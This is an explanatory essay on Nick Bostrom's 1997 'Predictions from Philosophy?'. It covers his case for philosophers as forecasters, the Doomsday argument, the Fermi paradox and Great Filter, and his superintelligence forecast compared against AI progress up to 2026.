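# Bostrom's "Predictions from Philosophy?": the 1997 case for philosophers as forecasters

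## The 1997 proposal: a philosophy that predicts

*Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", is an essay by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote it as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics (LSE) and published it on his own website. Bostrom proposes "a new type of philosophy, a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He argues that some philosophers should learn the basics of many sciences and then work on large questions about the future, such as how likely humanity is to survive the next hundred years. Several of the essay's questions appear again in *Superintelligence* (2014), his bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI.

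"Predictions from Philosophy?" is dated 9 April 1997, with revisions on 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998. After a short opening on the need for generalists, nearly all of it is examples of the work Bostrom has in mind. He begins with the Doomsday argument, the argument that your place in the order of human births is evidence that early extinction is more likely than you had thought. He then discusses the absence of visible aliens, superintelligent machines, the copying of minds into computers, cosmology, and whether all advanced civilisations end up alike. The last section introduces transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Bostrom warns at the start that he won't go deeply into any of these topics.

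### A philosophy department and a mailing list

In 1996 Bostrom joined an email discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation in California. Khatchadourian (2015) writes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, that Bostrom's dissertation on the Doomsday argument baffled his advisers at the LSE, who mostly left him alone. On the mailing list he found people who would argue with him about such ideas, and he tried out parts of the essay there. On 28 January 1997 he posted a passage on what would motivate a superintelligent machine, titled *Superintelligences' motivation*, and asked for comments. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, replied. A week after the first post, in *Re: Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom conceded that he should have called a certain value "internal" rather than "external", and the published essay has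 the corrected word.

Bostrom later recalled in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the list's postings varied greatly in quality, but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. He wanted transhumanism to have academic standing. In *Foundations of Transhumanism*, four days after the essay's first revision, he announced a website for scholarly transhumanist texts and remarked that a student who chose the topic for a master's thesis would struggle to convince her professors that it was more than science fiction. In February 1998, in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, he gave the new body the aim of making transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline". The essay's last section mentions this association and a conference of summer 1997, so Bostrom must have written part of it after April. He worries about respectability throughout the essay, and asks several times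 whether a university could take such work seriously.

### Degrees of belief

Bostrom states some of his conclusions as subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly someone believes a claim. Philosophers also call them "degrees of belief" or "credences", the terms used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. They are useful to forecasters because they apply even to events that have never happened. For example, a person can be 0.1 or 0.6 confident that humans will go extinct, even though nobody can rerun history many times and count how often they do.

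Degrees of confidence have to follow the rules of probability. If you give a claim 0.2, its denial must get 0.8. When evidence arrives, you use Bayes' theorem to update your confidence. You multiply your earlier odds by the ratio between how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. For example, if you are 0.2 confident that a colleague is away, your odds are 1 to 4. You then see that her office is dark, which is four times as likely if she is away. The odds become 4 to 4, and your confidence rises to 0.5.

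The rules of probability do not determine the number you start from, so two careful people can follow them and still disagree. A precise number can also be inaccurate. To check a forecaster's accuracy, you need many forecasts with known outcomes. You can then see, for example, whether the events she gave a probability of 0.7 happened about 70% of the time.

### Why a polymath, and why a philosopher

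Bostrom begins by saying that scientific knowledge had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War and that the speed of computer processors was doubling about every 18 months. He thinks this pace makes urgent a number of questions that belong to no single science. Most scientists consider these questions too difficult, so politicians and the popular press take them up, or nobody does.

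Bostrom argues that asking the relevant experts isn't enough, because somebody must decide which experts are relevant. A policy-maker advised by a physicist, a biologist and an economist has to judge how each contribution bears on the problem, and cannot do so without a sound grasp of the basic principles of all the disciplines involved. This is a good point, and it doesn't depend on exotic assumptions about the future, since a panel of specialists can be right about every part of a question and still have no one able to put the parts together.

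The person who could do this is what Bostrom calls a polymath, a generalist who learns the basics of many sciences to work on problems that no single science covers. He means this as a full-time occupation. In the section on aliens, he discusses the history of oxygen in the atmosphere and how long particular evolutionary steps took, then remarks that a philosopher who intended to write on the subject would have to learn a lot about these things before having an informed opinion.

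Bostrom gives three reasons for recruiting polymaths from philosophy, one of which is historical. Philosophers have been free to pursue whatever inquiry interested them, and on a view he describes as popular "among philosophers", this freedom produced the individual sciences one after another. The study of the future could begin in philosophy too, under the provisional name of "the philosophy of technological prediction". This history is real enough, but it concerns the founding of disciplines. Physics and psychology became good at prediction, to the extent that they did, after they had developed their own experiments and measurements.

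Another reason is that philosophers are trained to analyse and clarify concepts, which Bostrom considers a uniquely suitable foundation for the scientific knowledge a polymath needs. He admits that some philosophers may lack a feel for how science works in practice, and says they must develop one.

The remaining reason, and the most original, is that some old philosophical puzzles bear on what will happen. Polymaths too will divide their labour, and some of the problems they meet will therefore be philosophical. Bostrom's clearest examples are consciousness and personal identity. If a technician scanned your brain, destroying it in the process, and then ran a neuron-by-neuron simulation of it on a computer, would the simulation be conscious? If so, would it be you? Philosophers had discussed such cases for years without supposing that they had practical consequences.

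Bostrom argues that philosophical questions about personal identity and consciousness have practical consequences. If these questions have definite answers that people can reach by thinking hard enough, informed opinion will tend to converge on those answers, here and in any other intelligent civilisation. These beliefs will affect what people do. Those who think that uploading kills the original person will refuse it, and those who think computers can never be conscious will resist a gradual replacement of humans by machines. Whether people upload will in turn shape a great deal of the future. So a philosopher who solved the problem of personal identity today would have learned something about what later societies will choose.

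The later steps are plausible, but convergence is the weak one, and Bostrom says only that one could argue for it. Philosophers have worked on personal identity for centuries, and he notes in a footnote that even the favoured view is controversial. The argument also depends on what people will believe, whether or not it is true, and a sociologist might predict that better than a metaphysician. Moreover, if copies of minds are cheap to make, a small minority who accept uploading could fill the world with uploads even though most people reject it and the correct theory may count against it. Bostrom doesn't discuss this difficulty.

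### The objections and the burden of proof

Bostrom has an imagined critic object that the time when one genius could master all of science is long gone, and that progress now comes from specialists. He replies "Agreed", and says the world will need specialists as much as ever but also needs a few first-class minds who try to keep the whole in view. He knew the risk of dilettantism, having complained in *Re: >H Dilettantism* (1996), an exchange with himself on the mailing list, about people who made very strong claims in subjects in which they did not have even a first degree. The 1997 essay contains no method for telling a polymath from a dilettante, though the two can look much the same from outside.

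Other critics would say that the subject is speculation and belongs to science-fiction writers. Bostrom answers that universities already house aesthetics and political philosophy, which are no more solid. To those who hold that nothing can be known about such matters, he replies that this too is a philosophical thesis and needs an argument. He made a similar move on the list in September 1997, when another member, Dan Clemmensen, defined the "Singularity" as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied in *Re: Black Goo* that there would then be no Singularity for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction about what lay beyond it. He concedes more about the search for aliens, granting that writers on the subject had produced numbers with a false air of rigour, and that an answer to the main question can be no more certain than the answer to its most uncertain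 part. But some of the parts may be answerable on their own.

These replies work against someone who rules out all knowledge of the future in principle. They are weaker against a sceptic who points to how badly past forecasts have turned out, since that sceptic has an empirical argument.

Bostrom's more interesting defence is a paragraph about the burden of proof, which was not yet in *Attractors and Values*, the draft of the surrounding section that he posted on 1 February 1997. He argues that people will base very consequential decisions on guesses about the long-run future, "whether we explicitly recognise it or not". A government that ignores the possibility of a new technology has in effect guessed that it will not matter. One way to form such guesses is to study the issues, compare scenarios and apply scientific knowledge wherever it fits. Bostrom puts the burden of proof on anyone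 who thinks there is a better way, or that rational argument is not worth the trouble.

In a later essay, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom concedes that our need for realistic pictures of the future does not mean we can have them, and that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable. He still rejects the proposal, which he attributes to Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, that planners should do without prediction. But that proposal could be the "better way" he had challenged opponents to produce. For example, a city can build hospitals and keep reserves that would help in many emergencies without forecasting which one will come. The 1997 argument then supports a fairly modest claim, that people who are going to rely on a guess anyway have no good reason to leave out the physics or biology that bears on it.

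Bostrom also wants to keep disputes about values from taking over the discussion, so he proposes stating advice relative to a goal. "You should do X" becomes "If you want A, the most efficient action is X; if you want B, it is Y", which is a factual claim that people with different values can examine together. He wants advice to specify an agent as well, because the right action may differ for you, your interest group and your country. Stating advice this way separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts, but it doesn't make forecasting any easier, since one still has to know that X would bring about A.

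### Who else could do the job

Even if the world needs generalists who think carefully about the future, it doesn't follow that they should be philosophers. Several of the people whose work the essay draws on came from other fields. Brandon Carter, who conceived the Doomsday argument, was an astrophysicist. The material on molecular machines comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer, and much of the material on machine intelligence from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Among the main contributors to Bostrom's sample problems, the only clear example of a professional philosopher is John Leslie, who developed the Doomsday argument at book length. By August 1998, the transhumanists' *FAQ* entry on superintelligence listed philosophers among the many experts the subject would need, along with economists, military strategists, legislators and, this time, science-fiction writers.

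If Bostrom turned out to be a good forecaster, it would be hard to say which part of his education had helped. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), his first degree covered mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence as well as philosophy, and he then did postgraduate work in physics and computational neuroscience. When he later hired researchers for his institute at Oxford, he asked for "some kind of polymathy", and one of the first to arrive was a computational neuroscientist.

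The larger gap is that Bostrom cites no case in which philosophers put probabilities on future events and did better than engineers, historians or anybody else. There was little he could have cited. Bostrom (2008) wrote in *The doomsday argument* that "Rarely does philosophy make concrete predictions", and introduced that argument as an exception. Training in analysis may well help someone state a question clearly enough for it to have an answer. Finding out whether it also helps them get the answer right would require collecting forecasts on the same questions from people of different backgrounds and scoring them.

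### Idea Futures

The essay's last section describes a market that could do this, although Bostrom does not connect it with his case for philosophers. In "Idea Futures", which he calls a "simple but brilliant idea" of Hanson's, people bet on disputed scientific claims and on predictions of future events. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, had complained that academic institutions tend to reward being popular over being right, and wanted scientists to stake something on their claims.

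In its simplest form, the market trades a ticket that pays one dollar if a stated claim proves true and nothing if it proves false. If the ticket sells for 30 cents, traders as a group are treating the claim as about 30% likely. Someone who thinks it 50% likely expects to gain 20 cents by buying, and her purchases push the price up. Traders who are often wrong lose money. The price is public, and Bostrom expected it to give policy-makers a usable consensus estimate. Credentials play no part, so a philosopher would have to earn influence over the price the same way an engineer would.

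When Bostrom wrote, such markets faced legal obstacles. Hanson's web page on *Idea Futures* explained that betting was illegal in most of the world and that American regulators would demand an expensive review. A serious trial on scientific claims came much later, when economists at the Stockholm School of Economics, prompted by Hanson's paper, set up a market on which psychology findings would fail when other researchers repeated the experiments (Marginal Revolution, *Gambling Can Save Science*, 2015). The organisers reported that the market predicted the results better than a survey of scientists. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) called that interesting, but its author was unconvinced, partly because the project's definition of a successful repetition seemed fundamentally flawed.

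Even on the favourable reading, the trial concerned questions that experimenters could settle fairly soon, while many of Bostrom's would take decades. A trader who buys a ticket on the state of technology in forty years must tie up her money until then, and someone who bets correctly on human extinction cannot collect the winnings.

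## Two arguments about human survival: birth order and the silent sky

Two of the essay's sample problems concern how long humanity will last, and Bostrom remarks that they can lead to the same pessimistic conclusion from very different premises. The Doomsday argument starts from how many people were born before you, and the Fermi paradox from the lack of any observed sign of aliens, although the galaxy is old and has plenty of room for them.

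### Ten balls or a million

Bostrom introduces the Doomsday argument with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. If the left urn holds ten balls, the chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10. If it holds a million, the chance was 1 in a million, which is 100,000 times smaller. You began with even odds, so by Bayes' theorem the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that the left urn holds ten balls, a probability of 0.99999.

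Carter and Leslie reason about people in the same way. The urns become two possible human histories, and the balls become people numbered in order of birth. Bostrom puts your own number, your birth rank, at about 60 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. After considering risks such as war and plague, you give the smaller total a probability of only 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A rank of 60 billion is a thousand times as probable if the smaller total is correct, so the odds become 1,000 to 99. The probability that humanity ends at 100 billion rises from 1% to about 91%.

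This forecast gives a number of births but no date. In the example, the smaller total leaves 40 billion people to be born. At roughly 130 million births a year, that would take about three centuries, or longer if the population shrinks. A footnote in the essay adds that the count can include our biological or electronic successors, and that each choice of whom to count gives a separate prediction. If the count leaves out intelligent machines, a "doomsday" could simply mean that machines had replaced us.

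Bostrom considers the objection that a low birth rank can't prove anything, because every exact rank is improbable. He answers that a rank is evidence if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. In the example, the probabilities are 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 100 trillion, so your rank is 1,000 times more probable on the smaller total. You reach the same 91% without knowing your exact rank if you learn only that you are among the first 100 billion people, because this was certain on the smaller total and had a 1 in 1,000 chance on the larger. A rank of 5 trillion would have ruled out the smaller total.

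This reply succeeds, but the step from balls to people is harder to defend, because nobody picked you at random. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* supports the step with a hundred imaginary cubicles, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one person in each. If everyone bets that their cubicle is blue, ninety people win, compared with about fifty if everyone tosses a coin. So it seems that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. One can accept this reasoning for the cubicles, where all hundred people exist, and still doubt that it applies to people who may never be born.

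Bostrom wrote that he used to consider the argument flawed and thought he could explain why, but was "not so certain anymore". He also noticed that the people who rejected it each had their own theory of the mistake. Eleven years later, he reported that still nobody had found a simple or trivial flaw.

### Weighting by the number of observers

The main reply in the later literature, which the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks was the first to discuss, is that the argument leaves out a piece of evidence, namely that you exist at all. If 100 trillion people will live, there are a thousand times as many chances for one of them to be you. The self-indication assumption therefore tells you to weight each hypothesis by its number of observers before you look at your birth rank. On the numbers above, it works out like this:

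| Stage | Odds, 100 billion to 100 trillion | Probability of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| After weighting by observers | 1 to 99,000 | about 0.001% |
| After learning your birth rank | 1 to 99 | 1% |

The two effects cancel exactly, whatever totals you choose, because taking your existence into account multiplies each hypothesis's relative probability by the number of people it implies, and learning your birth rank divides it by the same number. You are left with the ordinary estimate of the dangers you started with.

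Bostrom's objection is a story about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally credible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since the self-indication assumption already makes the crowded universe a trillion times as likely. If they run it anyway and the result favours the emptier universe, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, the philosopher still gives odds of a million to one for the crowded universe. It's hard to believe that anyone could learn so much about physics just from existing.

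Recent papers have not settled the dispute. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) grants that the presumptuous philosopher is a problem, but finds a worse one in the rival view, which refuses to weight by observers. Under that view, two people who have shared everything they know can still be obliged to give different probabilities to the same objective event. *Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects the terms of the debate, arguing that no rule for assigning probabilities to which observer you are is rationally compelling. It concludes that nobody should use such probabilities alone to settle what the world contains. That would count against the Doomsday argument as much as against the presumptuous philosopher.

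Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), by contrast, keep the doomsday shift in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking you out of everyone who ever lives. If your birth rank is already part of the description, you could occupy only one place in the order, so a larger population doesn't make your existence more likely, while the chance of picking you still falls in proportion to the total. They call the effect mild, but in the example above it is the full factor of 1,000. They also accept the strange consequence that a woman who discovered she was the last human alive should lean towards thinking that few people had lived before her. They reply that she would have much better evidence about the past, which would far outweigh this inference.

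Philosophers and statisticians still disagree on whether your birth rank should multiply the odds of early extinction by a thousand or leave them unchanged. The birth-rank argument can't be used for forecasting until they resolve this, but it supports Bostrom's claim that an unsolved philosophical problem can bear on an empirical question.

### Four premises and a dead planet

The *Primer* mentions another way to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. If the universe contains many alien civilisations, and you count as a random sample from all intelligent beings, a second shift in probability cancels the one from your birth rank. But we see no sign of these civilisations, and Bostrom treats their absence as evidence about our prospects.

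He follows Hanson in speaking of a Great Filter, whatever step or steps stop almost all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. A few months before he wrote the essay, NASA had announced traces of life in a meteorite from Mars. Bostrom asks what would follow if life really had arisen there independently. He cites estimates of about ten billion habitable planets in our galaxy, and ten billion times as many in the visible universe. If life began twice in one solar system, it must have begun on a great many of them. He then sets out four premises, which he labels "problematic":

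1. Once a planet has primitive life, there is a significant probability that this life will evolve into a civilisation with technology like ours.
2. Such a civilisation, if it prospers for a few hundred years more, is likely to become able to build von Neumann probes, machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.
3. A civilisation with these probes can colonise space cheaply, at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant probability that it will choose to.
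4. If such a wave of colonisation crossed the Earth's path, we would notice.

Even with cautious numbers, these premises strongly suggest that we should see a wave of colonisation. Suppose that life arises on one habitable planet in a hundred, that one living planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, and that one civilisation in a hundred sends out probes. Our galaxy alone would then have produced a thousand waves, but we have noticed none. Bostrom concludes that if life arose independently on Mars, the probability that at least one of the four premises is false would be more than 0.99.

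What this means for humanity depends on which assumption fails. If primitive life hardly ever leads to civilisation, the improbable step is behind us and we have been lucky. If civilisations don't colonise space, or do so invisibly, we may be safe. Bostrom considers whether all advanced civilisations might converge on restraint, but he points out that among billions of them, a single exception would be enough to produce visible colonisation.

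The premise about probes is the worrying one, because humanity has yet to pass through that stage. Bostrom's example is strong nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. It might make the probes possible, but it might also be so dangerous that practically every civilisation that invents it destroys itself. Strictly, a civilisation that destroys itself has not "prospered", so the premise as he worded it could remain true. Even so, if almost every civilisation at our stage perishes before reaching the stars, we should expect to perish too. The premise could also fail harmlessly if nobody can build the probes, but Bostrom doubted that physics forbids them.

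### Quick, and therefore easy?

Bostrom tries to locate the filter by looking at how long each evolutionary step took. Humanoid apes became civilised humans in about two million years, which he takes as a reason to think the step was easy. He hopes to show that most of the filter doesn't lie in the last half-billion years of evolution, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

An obvious worry is that we could not have observed a failure. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) raises this worry about the origin of life, which also seems to have come early. If later steps usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, observers will exist only on the rare planets where every step happened in time. An early start may then have been necessary for us to exist, in which case it doesn't show how easily life begins.

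A rough calculation shows that the inference about apes partly survives this objection. Suppose the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If the step from ape to human is easy and takes two million years on average, there is about a 63% chance that it happens within the first two million. If it is so hard that it would normally take many billions of years, then on the few planets where it happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the billion years, so the chance that it happens in the first two million is 1 in 500. Such a fast transition is therefore about 300 times more likely if the step is easy, even though we only ever see successes.

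But this assumes that apes could have kept trying for a billion years. Suppose a promising lineage of apes dies out if it hasn't become human after three million years. A hard step that succeeds at all must then succeed within that time. The chance that it does so in the first two million years is about 67%, compared with 81% for an easy step, so speed is almost no evidence of whether the step was hard or easy. Bostrom's argument therefore also depends on how long the opportunity lasts and how many lineages get one.

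Biologists disagree about this step on other grounds too. Carter, the astrophysicist who conceived the Doomsday argument, argued in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life because evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the time available. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. His candidates were the genetic code and the last advance in the brain, and the second falls within Bostrom's two million years. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they argue that evolution had to stumble on both together. They offer this as a conjecture, which explains how the step could be hard but doesn't measure how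 improbable it was.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may instead have had to wait until the environment could support it, for instance with enough oxygen in the atmosphere. Bostrom raised the same possibility in 1997 about the sudden spread of animals in the Cambrian period. Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step is improbable merely because it seems to have happened once. Earlier instances may have died out, or the lineage that succeeded may have occupied the niche and kept others out. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic bacteria as permanent parts only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately about a hundred million years ago. Only three photosynthetic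 species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably not know they had existed. Human intelligence, too, may have begun to evolve in several lineages before ours took over.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter's model, but they suggest that the Great Filter argument depends on it. I think this overstates the connection for Hanson's and Bostrom's versions, which both start from the fact that we see no sign of alien civilizations.

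If nothing in our past was improbable, something else must explain the silence, possibly something in our future. Mills and colleagues also note that most researchers who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. That is a reasonable answer for faint radio signals, but a weaker one for a colonisation wave, which should have reached the Earth long ago.

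### Hoping to find nothing

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) returned to the Mars example, hoping that space probes would find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands". Traces of extinct bacteria would be bad news, because they would remove the origin of life from the list of improbable steps and leave more of the filter ahead of us. A fossil vertebrate would be far worse, because it would remove almost all the earlier steps in our evolution as well. He added that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could fill the galaxy in a couple of million years, so it would make little difference if a civilisation waited fifty thousand years before setting out.

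Bostrom also argues that any filter in our future must destroy nearly every civilisation. This rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which some civilisations would escape. A technology that every civilisation discovers and almost none survives would qualify. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes depopulation instead. To meet Bostrom's requirement, population decline would have to stop practically every intelligent species, including any group within it that kept having large families.

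Bostrom argues that we can't infer that life is common from the fact that it arose on Earth, because every observer comes from a planet where intelligent life arose, however rare such planets are. Brewer and colleagues calculate much the same result, finding that your existence shows only that observers were reasonably likely to arise somewhere. They contrast this with a method close to the self-indication assumption, under which a person who knew only that she existed could become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. If life is that common and the sky is still silent, the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. People who weight hypotheses by how many observers they imply, in order to escape the Doomsday argument, may therefore have more reason to fear the filter.

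### How point estimates create a paradox

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord question whether the silence should surprise anyone. All three were at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed. They criticise the habit of estimating the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for quantities such as the fraction of planets with life and the fraction of those with intelligence.

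They show the problem with a toy calculation, in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, and nine of these multiply to one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They then account for the uncertainty by drawing each factor at random from its range. The average is still 100 civilisations, but galaxies with very many civilisations raise that average, and 21.45% of galaxies have none. An empty galaxy seemed nearly impossible in the first calculation only because it treated guesses as known facts.

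The real uncertainties are much wider. Nobody knows how readily life begins, and Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of the rate spans hundreds of orders of magnitude. Before taking the silence into account, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The width of the range for life's rate of origin is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41%.

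They then ask which factors we should revise in light of the silence. Depending on the evidence used, their median estimate of how often life arises falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median for how long civilisations last falls by a factor of about two at most. When evidence counts against several claims taken together, Bayes' theorem leads us to revise most the ones we were least sure of. The silence is therefore very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

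This answers anyone who infers doom from the silence alone, but Bostrom's point about Mars mostly stands. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of the largest uncertainty. The filter could still be a later step in our past, such as the genetic code or complex cells, so the discovery would be stronger evidence of doom than the silence is, but not conclusive.

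### What Mars has shown so far

The meteorite has not supplied that evidence. In the 1998 revision of his essay, Bostrom reported that new analyses pointed to non-biological processes and that scientists were divided. Most specialists now favour the non-biological explanations.

A stronger candidate comes from Jezero Crater, where NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a mudstone called Cheyava Falls. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) calls the find one of the strongest potential biosignatures from Mars but stresses that it is not a detection of life. The rock contains organic carbon and small mineral "leopard spots". On Earth, microbes can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter, but scientists cannot rule out chemistry without life, according to Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a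 mudstone* (2026). Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, writes that in June 2026 researchers reported hundreds of detections of organic material in the rover's measurements of two mudstones. Laboratories on Earth would need the samples themselves to determine where the carbon came from, Inyama (2026) reports in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*.

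Nobody has an approved plan to fetch Perseverance's rock samples from Mars. Congress ended the existing return programme in January 2026 (Brown 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). An earlier estimate put the cost at about $11 billion and the samples' arrival in 2040. David (2026), in *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*, reports that a new NASA team will start work on a strategy in January 2027 and deliver its final report in the winter of 2027–2028.

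Even fossil microbes in a sample returned from Mars would not be enough on their own to support Bostrom's inference, which requires life that began independently of life on Earth. Rocks travel between planets, as the meteorite did, and might carry living cells. If Martian microbes were related to life on Earth, we would still know of only one origin of life in the solar system, and that origin could still be the improbable step.

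## Forecasts about machines, nanotechnology and the long run

The self-copying probes in Bostrom's argument about aliens would need technologies that nobody had in 1997. He expected several such technologies within a lifetime. He thought it more than 50% likely that someone would create one of them, superintelligence, within 40 years (by 2037), and "possibly much sooner".

### What Bostrom predicted, and why

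Bostrom defined superintelligence as a system far better than today's best humans "in every way". He named general intelligence, wisdom and creative science, and presumed that art and social skills would count too. A machine that surpassed every living mathematician but judged people badly would therefore not qualify. A looser definition near the end of the essay requires only that the system surpass the best humans in "practically every way". Both definitions leave open how the system works, and Bostrom allowed for simulated neural networks, conventional software, brain tissue grown outside the skull and even humans enhanced with drugs.

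Bostrom's case for the date began with hardware. If processor speed kept doubling every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law, processors would be about 100 million times faster after 40 years. But he considered the trend very uncertain beyond 15 years, because chips would then need a new kind of technology. Fifteen years of doubling would make processors only about 1,000 times faster. He also relied on Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power, without quoting a figure, to argue that hardware for human-level AI would be available within a few decades.

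The software would come from neuroscience, once researchers had worked out the basic principles of the networks of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Bostrom hoped that better instruments would reveal these principles within two decades. Programmers would then reproduce the networks on a fast enough computer. They could go beyond human level by speeding up the copy and adding neurons, though Bostrom admitted in a footnote that this was very oversimplified. The outside world would seem almost frozen to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

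Bostrom also pointed to projects already under way. Cog, an American robot, was supposed to match the non-linguistic behaviour of a two-year-old within a couple of years. PSYCHE, a European project, was meant to model as many of the brain's modules as possible. The goal of Japan's CAM-Brain project was an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, about a seventieth of his figure for the human brain.

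### How close AI has come

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours a skilled human would need (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The tasks mostly involve software. This length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the November 2026 update, which adds much longer tasks, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time barely changed, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

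Benchmarks may overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google reported for their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Progress has also been uneven. AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A system with these weaknesses does not outperform the best humans "in every way", so superintelligence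 in Bostrom's sense had not arrived by December 2026.

Forecasts mostly concern lower thresholds. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, with superintelligence as a further step. That would leave a few years to reach superintelligence before 2037, but Legg's 50% is an estimate for minimal AGI, not for Bostrom's event.

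The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more cautious. The report defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The panel was asked when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave 2047.

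The experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, again assuming that it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20%, well below the "more than 50%" that Bostrom gave to a more capable system by 2037. The comparison is imperfect, because a superintelligence that a company kept for its own use would fulfil his forecast but fail the panel's test.

The panel's dates may be too late. In the same survey, in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, though experts had underestimated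 it too. Bostrom's forecast now looks much more plausible than the panel's dates suggest. But the strongest evidence of fast progress comes from work with checkable answers, and his definition also requires wisdom and social skill, which are much harder to test.

### A good date for the wrong reasons

If superintelligence arrives by 2037, it probably won't come by the route Bostrom described. Companies train today's most capable models on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Their artificial neurons were partly inspired by biology, but nobody built the models by copying the cortex. Someone judging Bostrom's forecast in 2017 by progress in neuroscience would have concluded that it was failing.

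His remarks on hardware have aged better. He called massively parallel computing perhaps the most interesting approach, and the chips that run today's neural networks do huge numbers of calculations in parallel.

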